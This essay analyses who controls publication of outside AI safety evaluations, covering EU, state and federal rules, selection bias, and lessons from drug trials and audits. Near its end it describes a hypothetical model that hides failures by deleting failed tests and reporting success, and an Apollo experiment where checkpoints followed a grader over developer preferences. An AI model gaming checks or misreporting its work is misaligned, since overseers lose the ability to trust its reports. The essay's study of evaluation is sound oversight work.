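The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but doesn't require outside testers. The commitment to use outside testers comes from the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

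Under the code, independent external evaluators should test a model that could pose systemic risk. The code exempts models that are no riskier than one already assessed, and developers that searched early but couldn't find qualified evaluators. The developer chooses the evaluators and describes their work in a model report for the AI Office. It may not redact this report for commercial reasons, although national security law may require some redactions.

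The developer should also give the AI Office any available reports by the evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. The code says evaluators should keep control over publication of their findings, but an NDA takes precedence, so a developer can restrict publication by contract and still satisfy the code.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. The developer publishes a summary of the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary can leave out commercially sensitive information. A reader may learn the general results of a risk assessment but not what the outside evaluator concluded.

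The code provides more support for research after a model's release. Developers should give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with few safeguards. They may not retaliate against these evaluators for publishing if the evaluators follow stated rules. They also may not block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless exceptional circumstances, such as a serious increase in risk, require a longer delay.

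This deadline is the strongest publication rule in the measures compared here. It applies only to evaluators a developer admits under the code, so it doesn't help researchers the developer rejected. It also comes too late for findings that should have affected the decision to release the model.

### Illinois's mandatory audit

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The Act largely follows the California and New York laws but also requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These developers are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

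The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with its duties under the Act, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework. Zvi Mowshowitz had criticised OpenAI's embedded assessments for omitting this check. But a developer can pass a compliance audit with a weak framework. If it promised only three easy tests and ran them all, the auditor could report full compliance even though the model was still dangerous.

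The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises, take no copies and keep information confidential. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a close business partnership, such as Anthropic's with Accenture, would disqualify an auditor.

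The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted version. It may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. A developer that doesn't publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one.

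This is better than giving the developer a right of approval, because the developer can't legally suppress the whole report for being unfavourable. But the auditor gets no express right to publish anything itself or to object publicly to a redaction, and the developer can impose confidentiality. If the developer removes an important criticism and calls it a trade secret, the auditor may know that this is false but be unable to tell anyone outside the company, except perhaps through one of the whistleblower routes above.

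The state may not see the criticism either. Under the text the Illinois General Assembly passed, the developer sends a redacted report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. When those offices request access, they get it "with redactions". The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests, which suggests legislators expected that the state might sometimes hold a full report, but it does not clearly oblige the developer to hand one over. Developers must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a model is in use, plus five years, and the attorney general might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit.

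### California and New York

California already requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. New York will require developers to describe their use of third parties when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a similar rule. A developer might satisfy a duty to describe third-party involvement with one sentence naming the evaluator and the subject it tested, without revealing what the evaluator found. Of the three states, only Illinois requires developers to bring in an independent auditor, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes.

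California added two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for designating "independent verification organisations" and explicitly makes using them voluntary for developers, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements and criteria. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry for AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

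Under SB 813, a designated organisation must be free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations", but that standard doesn't mention control over publication. An assessor could therefore reach its conclusions freely, deliver them to the developer, and still be bound by an NDA. The annual reports it must submit to the state cover its methods, its funding and changes to its own application, but not what it found at each company.

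Developers may still have a practical reason to volunteer. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer could use a good audit in its defence, so it has a reason to disclose favourable findings. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, presents the voluntary framework as flexible, but the drawback for readers is that SB 813 does not require developers to disclose bad audits.

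### The proposed FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that would go further than Illinois. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed it before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of outside scrutiny, depending on a company's size over the preceding three years:

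- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would need an annual audit of compliance with its own safety framework.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also face assessments by organisations licensed by the Commerce Department.

In the licensed assessments, assessors would judge whether the developer's framework and practices are good enough, which is harder than what the Illinois audit requires. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a model meets it, even with full access.

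The bill also gives assessors a reason to report bad news. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk, unless it could show that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Softening a report to please a client would therefore put the assessor's licence at risk. The same threat might lead assessors to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make serious warnings harder to spot.

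But this incentive concerns what an assessor tells the government. The bill provides for submitting assessment reports securely and sharing them with state attorneys general who ask to take part. It permits redactions and requires reasons for them, but leaves much of the procedure to later regulations. What the public learns could depend as much on those regulations as on the Act itself.

The bill's supporters argue that it would reach only the companies that can afford such scrutiny. Representative Scott Franklin said it would spare start-ups unnecessary paperwork, in a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. An earlier draft from the same lead sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also included a part on whistleblower protections.

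If Congress passed a federal audit requirement, it might replace some of the auditing required in Illinois. SB 315 lets the state accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal audit is at least substantially equivalent. Developers could then avoid two audits of the same practices, but what gets published about them would depend more on the federal rules.

### The White House Accord

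Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI have also made a voluntary commitment at federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which their heads signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

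The reported commitments do not specify whether the auditor may publish its report, what the company may remove from it, or whether the government receives an unredacted copy. They also do not specify what happens if a company replaces an auditor after an unfavourable finding.

As reported, the accord is compatible both with OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publish and with its ban on Transluce's results about internal-only models.

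## Does a developer's control over publication mislead the public?

A developer's control over publication misleads the public if unfavourable reports are more likely to go unpublished than favourable ones and outsiders can't tell how many are missing. If a developer instead blocked one report in five at random, the public would learn less about its models, but the published reports would still give a fair picture.

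### Why the published reports might be selective

The argument that developers' control misleads the public has three premises:

1. Developers prefer favourable reports. News of a serious danger can delay a release, worry customers and attract regulators. Developers do accept some criticism, partly because few people would trust an evaluator that only ever praised them.
2. Developers can influence which reports appear and what they contain. OpenAI's published contract terms give it a right of approval, and developers without one can usually still redact.
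3. Readers can't see what is missing. This varies a good deal. Anthropic let METR say publicly that its 2026 reviews were under way, but any company could have left METR's Frontier Risk Report silently.

An example with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that evaluators carry out 100 assessments and find a serious problem in 30 of them. Developers let half of those 30 reports appear, and 95% of the other 70. On average, the result is:

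| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Published | 15 | 66.5 | 81.5 |
| Not published | 15 | 3.5 | 18.5 |

Evaluators found a serious problem in 30% of cases, but about 18% of the published reports describe one. Readers would therefore underestimate how often models have serious problems, even if every report were accurate.

If evaluators find serious problems in a share *s* of assessments, and developers publish a fraction *a* of the reports describing such problems and a fraction *b* of the rest, then the share of published reports that describe serious problems is *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*). When *a* and *b* are equal, this is the true share, *s*, however many reports are missing. A reader who knew the ratio of *a* to *b* could correct for the distortion, but nobody outside the developers knows that ratio for AI assessments.

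Now suppose developers announce every assessment when it begins. Readers can then count the missing reports, and 15 of the 18.5, or about 81%, are unfavourable. If an announced report never appears, a reader who knows the publication rates should raise the estimated chance of a serious problem from 30% to 81%. Developers would gain much less by blocking an unfavourable report, because its absence would suggest a serious problem almost as strongly as the report itself.

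Secrecy about the engagement removes this clue. Suppose outsiders have not assessed another 100 models, which are just as likely to have serious problems. A reader who finds no report on a model can't tell whether the developer blocked it or nobody tested the model. Of the 118.5 models without a report, 45 (38%) have a serious problem. That is so close to 30% that the reader learns very little from the missing report.

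### Evaluators who want to be invited back

A developer may get a more favorable report without blocking or editing anything. An evaluator that needs access to the developer's next model has a reason to soften its report on the current one, and METR has admitted leaving out some unflattering claims partly because of its relationships with the companies.

If evaluators in the example describe five of the 15 published serious problems as minor, readers see serious problems in about 12% of reports. Counting the missing reports wouldn't reveal this understatement, because all five reports were published. Taking away the developer's right of approval wouldn't prevent it either.

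A commenter on METR's post about the Frontier Risk Report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the developer needs the evaluation. That is probably true of a nonprofit that studies unreleased models. But a developer that wants the public to believe a report also needs an evaluator with a reputation for honesty, which the evaluator could lose by calling a dangerous model safe.

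Reputational pressure works to some extent in financial auditing. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a paper from the American think tank Brookings, cites Ernst & Young, whose reputation suffered after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard. According to the paper, reputation is unlikely to discipline auditors of hiring software in the same way, because the harm falls on individual applicants and is hard to trace. AI safety evaluators are somewhere in between. People would remember who had cleared a model that went on to cause a disaster, but they might never connect a smaller failure with a softened paragraph in an evaluator's report.

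### Publication clauses in drug trials

Medicine has the best data on publication clauses. An ethics committee has to approve a trial and keeps its protocol, which sets out how the trial will run. Researchers can compare archived protocols with the journal articles that followed and count the trials that produced no article.

In 2006, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols of 88 Danish clinical trials, 44 approved in 1994 and 1995 and 44 in 2004. The protocols restricted the investigators' right to publish in 40 of the earlier trials and 41 of the later ones. The sponsoring companies could have prevented publication in half of the trials. None of the published articles from the earlier group mentioned the restrictions.

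Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, read a larger sample of 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned a publication agreement, and in 393 of the 456 (86%) the company could "disapprove or at least review" a proposed article. The 86% includes both protocols that let a company block an article and protocols that only let it comment, because much of the wording was too ambiguous for the researchers to separate the two.

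The articles often omitted these terms and sometimes misled readers about them. Kasenda and colleagues found articles for 268 trials whose terms they knew, and 197 of the articles (74%) did not mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained a restriction.

It is much less clear that the clauses prevented results from being published. Articles appeared for 61% of the trials with restrictions and 72% of those without. But only 39 trials had an agreement without restrictions, and if four fewer of them had led to an article, the two rates would have been almost the same. Academic investigators rather than companies ran 25 of the 39, so these trials may have differed from the others in other ways. Across the whole sample, company-sponsored and investigator-sponsored trials had the same publication rate,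 60%. Kasenda and colleagues say they cannot estimate how much the agreements affected what was published.

They also did not compare favourable with unfavourable results, so their figures can't show whether results were selected as in the invented example. They do cite earlier studies that linked whether a trial outcome was published to the direction of the result. One of those studies covered trials funded by a Canadian public agency, so a company's veto can't be the only cause of selective reporting. Researchers and journals may also lose interest in a disappointing result.

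Restrictions were still common a decade later. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues used Denmark's freedom of information law to get documents on 42 trials approved in late 2012 and early 2013 (*Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, 2021). They found explicit restrictions in 29 of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored, but in only one of the ten that were partly sponsored. In 21 of the 42 trials the sponsor could delay publication, and in 13 the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments. None of the pat's consent documents mentioned the restrictions. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not share their detailed data.

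Medical journals have tried to discourage such clauses. In 2015 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advised authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to a study's data or their ability to publish "when and where they choose". In a 2004 survey that Kasenda and colleagues describe, about 85% of 107 American medical schools said they would not approve a contract that let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish them. Editors and universities have some power over these contracts because academics need journal articles and jobs. AI evaluators mostly publish on their own websites, so no editor can insist on seeing the contract.

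The comparison with AI has other weaknesses. AI has no equivalent of the ethics committees' archives, so nobody could repeat these studies for AI assessments, and readers of AI reports know even less about what is missing. Drug researchers also name a trial's main outcome in advance, whereas an AI evaluator often has to judge what counts as a serious problem, which leaves more room to soften the findings. Other differences strengthen the developers' case. A developer can retrain its model after a bad assessment, so the problem might no longer exist by the time a report appeared, whereas a drug stays the same after a bad trial. A report on an AI model's flaws could also teach someone how to cause harm, which an article about a failed drug rarely does.

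### Meta's research on the 2020 election

In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to let outside academics study how its platforms affected that year's American election. The academics had more freedom to publish than most AI evaluators. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. It could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text.

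Meta also addressed the problem of missing reports by promising that it and the researchers would record their plans and hypotheses in advance, so that people could check that they "didn't hide any of the results" (Facebook, 2020). Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the Meta 2020 US election research partnership as its rapporteur. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings, conducted 41 interviews and had access to emails and drafts. In the journal *Science*, he concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but that the project was not a model for future collaborations, because it was "independence by permission". He explained his reasoning to Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

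Meta controlled the data. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen, but they did not have the raw data on their own computers. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, Meta refused to give an academic team data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another team on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

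Meta also influenced which questions the academics studied, and in what order. They could test existing options, such as replacing the usual feed with posts in chronological order, but Meta did not let them invent new features that might reduce polarisation, as some wanted to. Its staff also recommended finishing the experiments on the platform first, and they had told Wagner that these were probably the least likely to show large effects. So the first four of 17 planned papers produced headlines suggesting that Facebook was not the problem. Meta may have had an innocent reason for recommending this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in a leading journal, and the academics agreed to it.

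Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, publicly presented the papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought Clegg's statement went beyond what the papers showed, and *Science* also objected. Meta had wanted to release the statement before the papers came out, but held it back when the lead academics protested.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, said that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Both statements are defensible if Meta was referring to control over findings. But a casual reader of the first headlines could have formed too favourable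 an impression of Facebook, even though Meta had suppressed nothing.

AI evaluators are in a weaker position than these academics because a specialised evaluator may need the same few developers every year. The academics had university jobs, and some were long-standing critics of Meta. The Meta project's first papers also came out in the summer of 2023, nearly three years after the election, and a report on an AI model would be of little use after that long. The sensitive material at Meta was mostly users' private information, which is easier to separate from a study's conclusions than the workings of a safeguard are.

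### Two audits of hiring software

In 2020 two companies that sell hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, each paid outsiders to check whether their products were fair. American regulators use a rough test for discrimination called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a selection method raises concern if it passes one group, such as women, at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group.

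HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the author Cathy O'Neil, to review assessments that scored applicants on video interviews and games. According to Brookings, ORCAA examined HireVue's documents but did not analyse its data or test its models. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) disclosed that it covered a single use of HireVue's ready-made assessments and excluded those built for particular clients. It also warned that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business.

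HireVue (2021) called the same case "a representative use case" in its press release. It also quoted ORCAA's finding that "the assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias, but replaced "the" with its own name in square brackets, which made the finding sound as if it covered all the company's assessments. Anyone who wanted to compare the press release with the report had to sign a legal agreement first, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

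Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid $104,465 and got 30 days to review any publication for patentable inventions and its own proprietary information. It could have the proprietary information removed and could delay publication by up to another 30 days to file a patent application, but it could not otherwise edit the text or limit distribution of the results. If pymetrics did not reply in time, the university could publish, whereas under OpenAI's research licence a tester who gets no reply cannot. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could start fixing the problems during the review and have its efforts recorded in the report.

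The auditors also got much deeper access than ORCAA did. Christo Wilson, who led the team, writes in *Algorithm Audits* that pymetrics handed over source code, documentation and representative data without knowing which tests the team would run. In return, Wilson signed an agreement not to work for a competitor. He has published the contract and all of the final report except one section on the company's training system.

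But even these terms did not guarantee that the public was fully informed. The auditors mainly checked whether pymetrics' code carried out the four-fifths test as the company claimed. Brookings notes that they did not disclose bias statistics for the finished models. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the academic paper on the audit, had eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. Kasenda and colleagues warn that employees who co-write an article can influence it regardless of the contract's terms. The original audit report, however, was the university team's work alone.

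In May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a much larger study of pymetrics' software, in which researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities analysed more than four million applications to 156 employers. More than a quarter of the applications from Black job seekers were for positions where the algorithm's results would trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination. This finding doesn't prove the earlier audit wrong, because code can apply a test faithfully and still produce unequal results with real applicants, and the software may have changed since 2020. But someone who remembered only that pymetrics had passed an independent audit would have been too confident in the software.

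Two audits can't show how much the publication terms mattered, because the auditors also differed in their access, methods and dependence on clients. Hiring software is also easier to judge than a frontier AI model, because it has a numerical legal standard and outsiders can sometimes check its results years later in records of real applications. Nobody outside the developer can do that for a model that was never released. New York City now requires employers that use certain hiring tools to publish bias audits (*Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025), so those employers no longer choose whether the public sees one.

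### The case for confidentiality

Developers can answer that a somewhat misleading set of reports is better than almost no reports. In the invented example of 100 assessments, where developers controlled publication, evaluators found 30 serious problems and published 15. If developers lost all control over publication and responded by allowing only 40 assessments, evaluators would find 12 serious problems at the same rate and publish all of them. With developer control, the public gets a worse idea of how common serious problems are, but it learns about 15 of them instead of 12, and developers can fix 30 instead of 12.

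With these figures, openness reveals more problems only if developers still allow more than half of the assessments. The dispute is therefore largely about how many developers would refuse, which nobody has measured. Developers might refuse most often when they expect bad results, which would strengthen the case for confidentiality. But if a developer refused publicly, readers could draw their own conclusions.

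The evidence from other fields is mixed. Wagner thought the academics on the election project could not have done their research without Meta's cooperation. He also said that academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. The election project's academics turned down that arrangement to protect their independence, and did not get the raw data. At pymetrics, the auditors got source code and kept the right to publish, so deep access doesn't always require giving the company a veto over publication.

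Confidentiality may also make people more candid. An engineer can speculate more freely about a weakness if the remark won't appear in a newspaper. Companies told METR privately about incidents they had not made public, and they would probably have shared less with an evaluator that could publish everything, although nobody has tested this.

Private findings can also lead to improvements. ORCAA's audit offers little evidence on whether HireVue's software was fair, but it prompted the company to examine the roughly 5% of video answers that its system set aside for a human to score. The share set aside differed between ethnic groups, mainly because of very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue started scoring these by algorithm, which closed the gap. But ORCAA relied on the company's account of its repairs, so readers had to trust HireVue on whether the fix worked. METR's private questions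 likewise led Anthropic to correct one of its reports in 2025.

These examples support temporary confidentiality better than permanent secrecy. The pymetrics contract gave the company a month to respond to unfavorable findings before they could be published. Kasenda and colleagues take a similar view of drug trials. They accept that a pending patent can justify delaying results but not withholding them completely, and they think a general reference to confidentiality justifies neither.

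A better reason for lasting secrecy is that some details are dangerous, but an NDA is only one protection against leaks. Charnock and colleagues also list temporary accounts, document reading rooms and escorts, and think such measures can probably control the risk. These measures protect the details without giving the developer a say over the conclusions. But a conclusion can also help attackers. If an evaluator announces that a released model gives good advice on a particular pathogen, would-be attackers learn which model to try. It would be reasonable to wait until the developer has fixed or withdrawn the model, even if the report contains no instructions.

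### What can be said about AI so far

Nobody can calculate what share of unfavourable AI assessments goes unpublished, because there is no public list of the assessments that evaluators have begun. There is no publicly known case of a developer blocking an evaluator's finished safety report. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since the evaluator might be forbidden to mention the report. But if it happened often, someone would probably have talked by now, because many people move between evaluators and developers.

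The published reports are some evidence against heavy censorship, since Anthropic allowed METR's harsh May 2026 review to be published despite having a veto. But these reports come disproportionately from METR, which may be better than other evaluators at negotiating its terms.

Between 2023 and 2026, METR gained both deeper access and more freedom to publish, and it thanked the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report for improvements in both. Its history also suggests that an evaluator doesn't always have to give up one to get the other. But developers could say that METR earned the better terms by keeping their secrets in the earlier years, and the record fits that explanation just as well.

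The best-documented distortions in AI are less drastic than blocking a report. METR and its fellow investigators have described softening their texts, working within questions that a developer had agreed to, and losing evidence to redaction, as when OpenAI allowed them only thirty excerpts of its agents' raw reasoning. Outsiders can only infer that these changes make developers look safer than they are, since they can't compare the published texts with what the evaluators would otherwise have written. A public list of assessments would reveal a missing report but none of these changes.

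## Which terms would protect secrets without giving the developer a veto?

A contract can let the developer remove specified secrets and let the evaluator decide everything else, including the conclusions and whether to tell readers that something was removed. The hard part is defining the secrets narrowly enough that the developer can't use the definition to suppress an unwelcome finding. Evaluators, developers and researchers have proposed terms, and a few existing agreements go further than some of these proposals.

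AEF-1 is a voluntary set of "minimum operating conditions" from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators. Under AEF-1, evaluators publish a disclosure answering questions about the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In September 2026, evaluators also set out minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The signatories want independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI announced its own principles for assessors the same month.

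The table compares these proposals with some of the most open terms already in use:

| Clause | Evaluators' proposals | OpenAI's principles and stated practice | An open term already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of conclusions | Evaluators (letter) | Assessors | No veto over METR's embedded team at Anthropic |
| Grounds for redaction | Not reported | Sensitive or confidential information | Narrow categories that Anthropic and METR fixed in advance |
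| Telling readers about redactions | Not reported | Allowed for major redactions | METR may object publicly to Anthropic's redactions |
| Deadlines | Often at least 20 business days for testing (AEF-1) | Scope and access agreed before testing | 30-day review at pymetrics, after which silence counted as consent |
| Disputes | Not reported | Not reported | A first-page warning if the two sides can't agree on wording (Hugging Face report) |
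| Funding and conflicts | Disclosure (AEF-1); no other significant business with the developer (letter) | Disclosure of conflicts | METR takes no payment, but accepts free use of models |
| Retaliation | Protection for evaluators (letter) | Not reported | Ban on punishing evaluators admitted under the EU code of practice for publishing |
| Start or early end of an assessment | Not reported | Not reported | Anthropic let METR announce reviews under way |

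Two other documents focus on how to run an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes how its member companies bring in outsiders "where appropriate". *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the security risks of giving outsiders access. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, published that paper with Google's support, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all.

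### Who decides what is secret?

OpenAI and the evaluators agree that assessors should control their findings, so the remaining dispute is mostly about evidence. The main weakness of OpenAI's principles is the phrase "sensitive information", which can cover almost everything inside an AI company. OpenAI's power to redact is limited, because evaluators may disclose major redactions and OpenAI's agreement with Apollo forbids cutting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI still decides which information is sensitive.

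A list of permitted grounds for withholding information, fixed before testing starts, would constrain the developer more. One possible list comes from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), which recommends withholding sensitive details if sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or make the evaluation less valid. The last ground covers test questions, for example. Commercial secrecy is not on the list. A contract that allowed only these grounds would suit readers very well, but few developers would open their training records on those terms.

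Hurel and colleagues identify seven risks that could form the basis of a list more acceptable to developers:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- methods of bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised login credentials
- access that continues after the work has ended

The paper's list of risks does not include embarrassment. If a contract allowed redactions only for these risks, a developer that wanted to cut a passage would have to say which one applied. The paper doesn't propose using the list this way. A developer could also stretch "accidental exposure" to cover nearly any internal fact, so the contract would need examples of what each risk covers and what it doesn't.

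The paper mainly proposes protecting secrets before anyone drafts a report. It matches types of access to risks and then to technical, procedural and contractual safeguards, and assigns each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. Evaluators would see only what they need, for a limited time. The strongest objection is that a small nonprofit may not be able to afford the secure offices and dedicated staff that a large consultancy can, so strict security rules could leave developers with a few wealthy evaluators to choose from. Hurel and colleagues respond that the rules should be proportionate to the access, so someone who only sends prompts to a model would face lighter rules than someone who can read its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

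Google funded the paper, which is a reason to read it with some care, since developers benefit when people treat access mainly as a security problem. But the experts thanked in the paper include Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence.

Even a good list won't prevent disputes. The developer could make the final decision while the evaluator objects in public, as at Anthropic, or the two sides could ask a neutral expert under an NDA to decide. An expert's decision would be fairer but slower, and qualified experts without ties to either side are rare. A sensible rule would be to publish on time with the disputed passage removed and marked, and restore it later if the expert sides with the evaluator. The developer could then delay only that passage by prolonging the argument.

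### Deadlines and missing assessments

Evaluators need enough time to test a model, as well as a deadline for the developer's review. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. According to NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got four days, and it noted in its AEF-1 disclosure that at least 20 days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

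The best argument against AEF-1 is that it sets a weak minimum if an evaluator can get a fifth of the recommended time and still go ahead. But an evaluator that refused the test would have told the public nothing about Astra, and readers who know it lasted four days can give the result less weight. SecureBio has built its own principles on AEF-1 and says it applies them to every assessment, so readers can compare conditions across models. To make developers allow 20 days, most evaluators would probably have to refuse shorter tests together, because a developer needs only one willing evaluator to say that outsiders tested its model.

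The most useful rule for the developer's review is that no reply by the deadline counts as consent. The length of the review also matters, because if testing ends ten days before a release, a 30-day review means that customers will have used the model for almost three weeks before they can read the report. A week was enough for the companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report to comment on the draft. A flaw that attackers could exploit may need longer, as in coordinated disclosure of software flaws, but the extra delay can apply only to the dangerous details.

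The proposals offer much less for assessments that never produce a report. A clause could require both sides to announce when an assessment begins and allow the evaluator to say if it ended early. The developer might object that an announcement would reveal an unreleased product. To avoid this, the evaluator could register the assessment privately with a third party, which would publish the entry when the model is released or after a fixed period.

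Terms for early endings are harder to set, because some companies might refuse to take part without a silent exit like the one METR offered. Publishing only the number of companies that left would not hide their identities well, because so few companies build the most capable models that readers could often guess which ones had left.

### Money, personal ties and retaliation

Disclosure rules let readers see a conflict of interest but don't remove it. METR disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. The letter's ban on other significant business would not cover these relationships.

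A ban on all such ties would exclude many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. It makes more sense to disclose personal ties and keep the people who have them out of decisions about redactions.

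Funding is easier to separate from the testing. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of the companies' models. Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money.

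The Forum belongs to the developers, so if it also chose the evaluators, they would still have to please the developers as a group. An independent board could choose the evaluators instead. But a board that depended on the developers' contributions might still avoid an evaluator they all disliked, so the contributions would have to be hard to withdraw.

Protection from retaliation is the hardest of the letter's demands to guarantee by contract, because an evaluator can seldom prove why a developer didn't invite it back. An agreement covering several future models would help, since the developer would have to break it to drop an evaluator that criticized it.

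Employees who speak to evaluators also need protection. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, though OpenAI disputed this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would make such disputes easier to avoid or settle.

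### One finding under four sets of terms

A hypothetical example shows how much these terms can change a report. An evaluator gives an unreleased model 500 programming tasks. In 60 runs (12%), the model fails and conceals the failure, for instance by deleting a failed test and reporting success. An earlier checkpoint conceals failures in 10 of 500 runs (2%).

According to its training records, the developer introduced an automatic grader between the two checkpoints that gave higher scores to reports of finished work. The evaluator concludes that the grader probably taught the model to conceal failures and that later models trained the same way may do so too. The grader's design is a trade secret.

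Apollo found a difference of this kind in an experiment that MINT Research describes. Apollo gave additional training to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training. In one scenario that involved breaking a promise, a late checkpoint followed the grader rather than the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one.

Here is what the public might read about the invented model:

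| Terms | What the report contains | What readers can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | Nothing if the developer refuses; otherwise, wording that both sides accept | Whether there was a report, or how much it changed |
| Undisclosed redaction of any confidential information | The model sometimes reported success after failing | That the evaluator measured a rate and found a probable cause |
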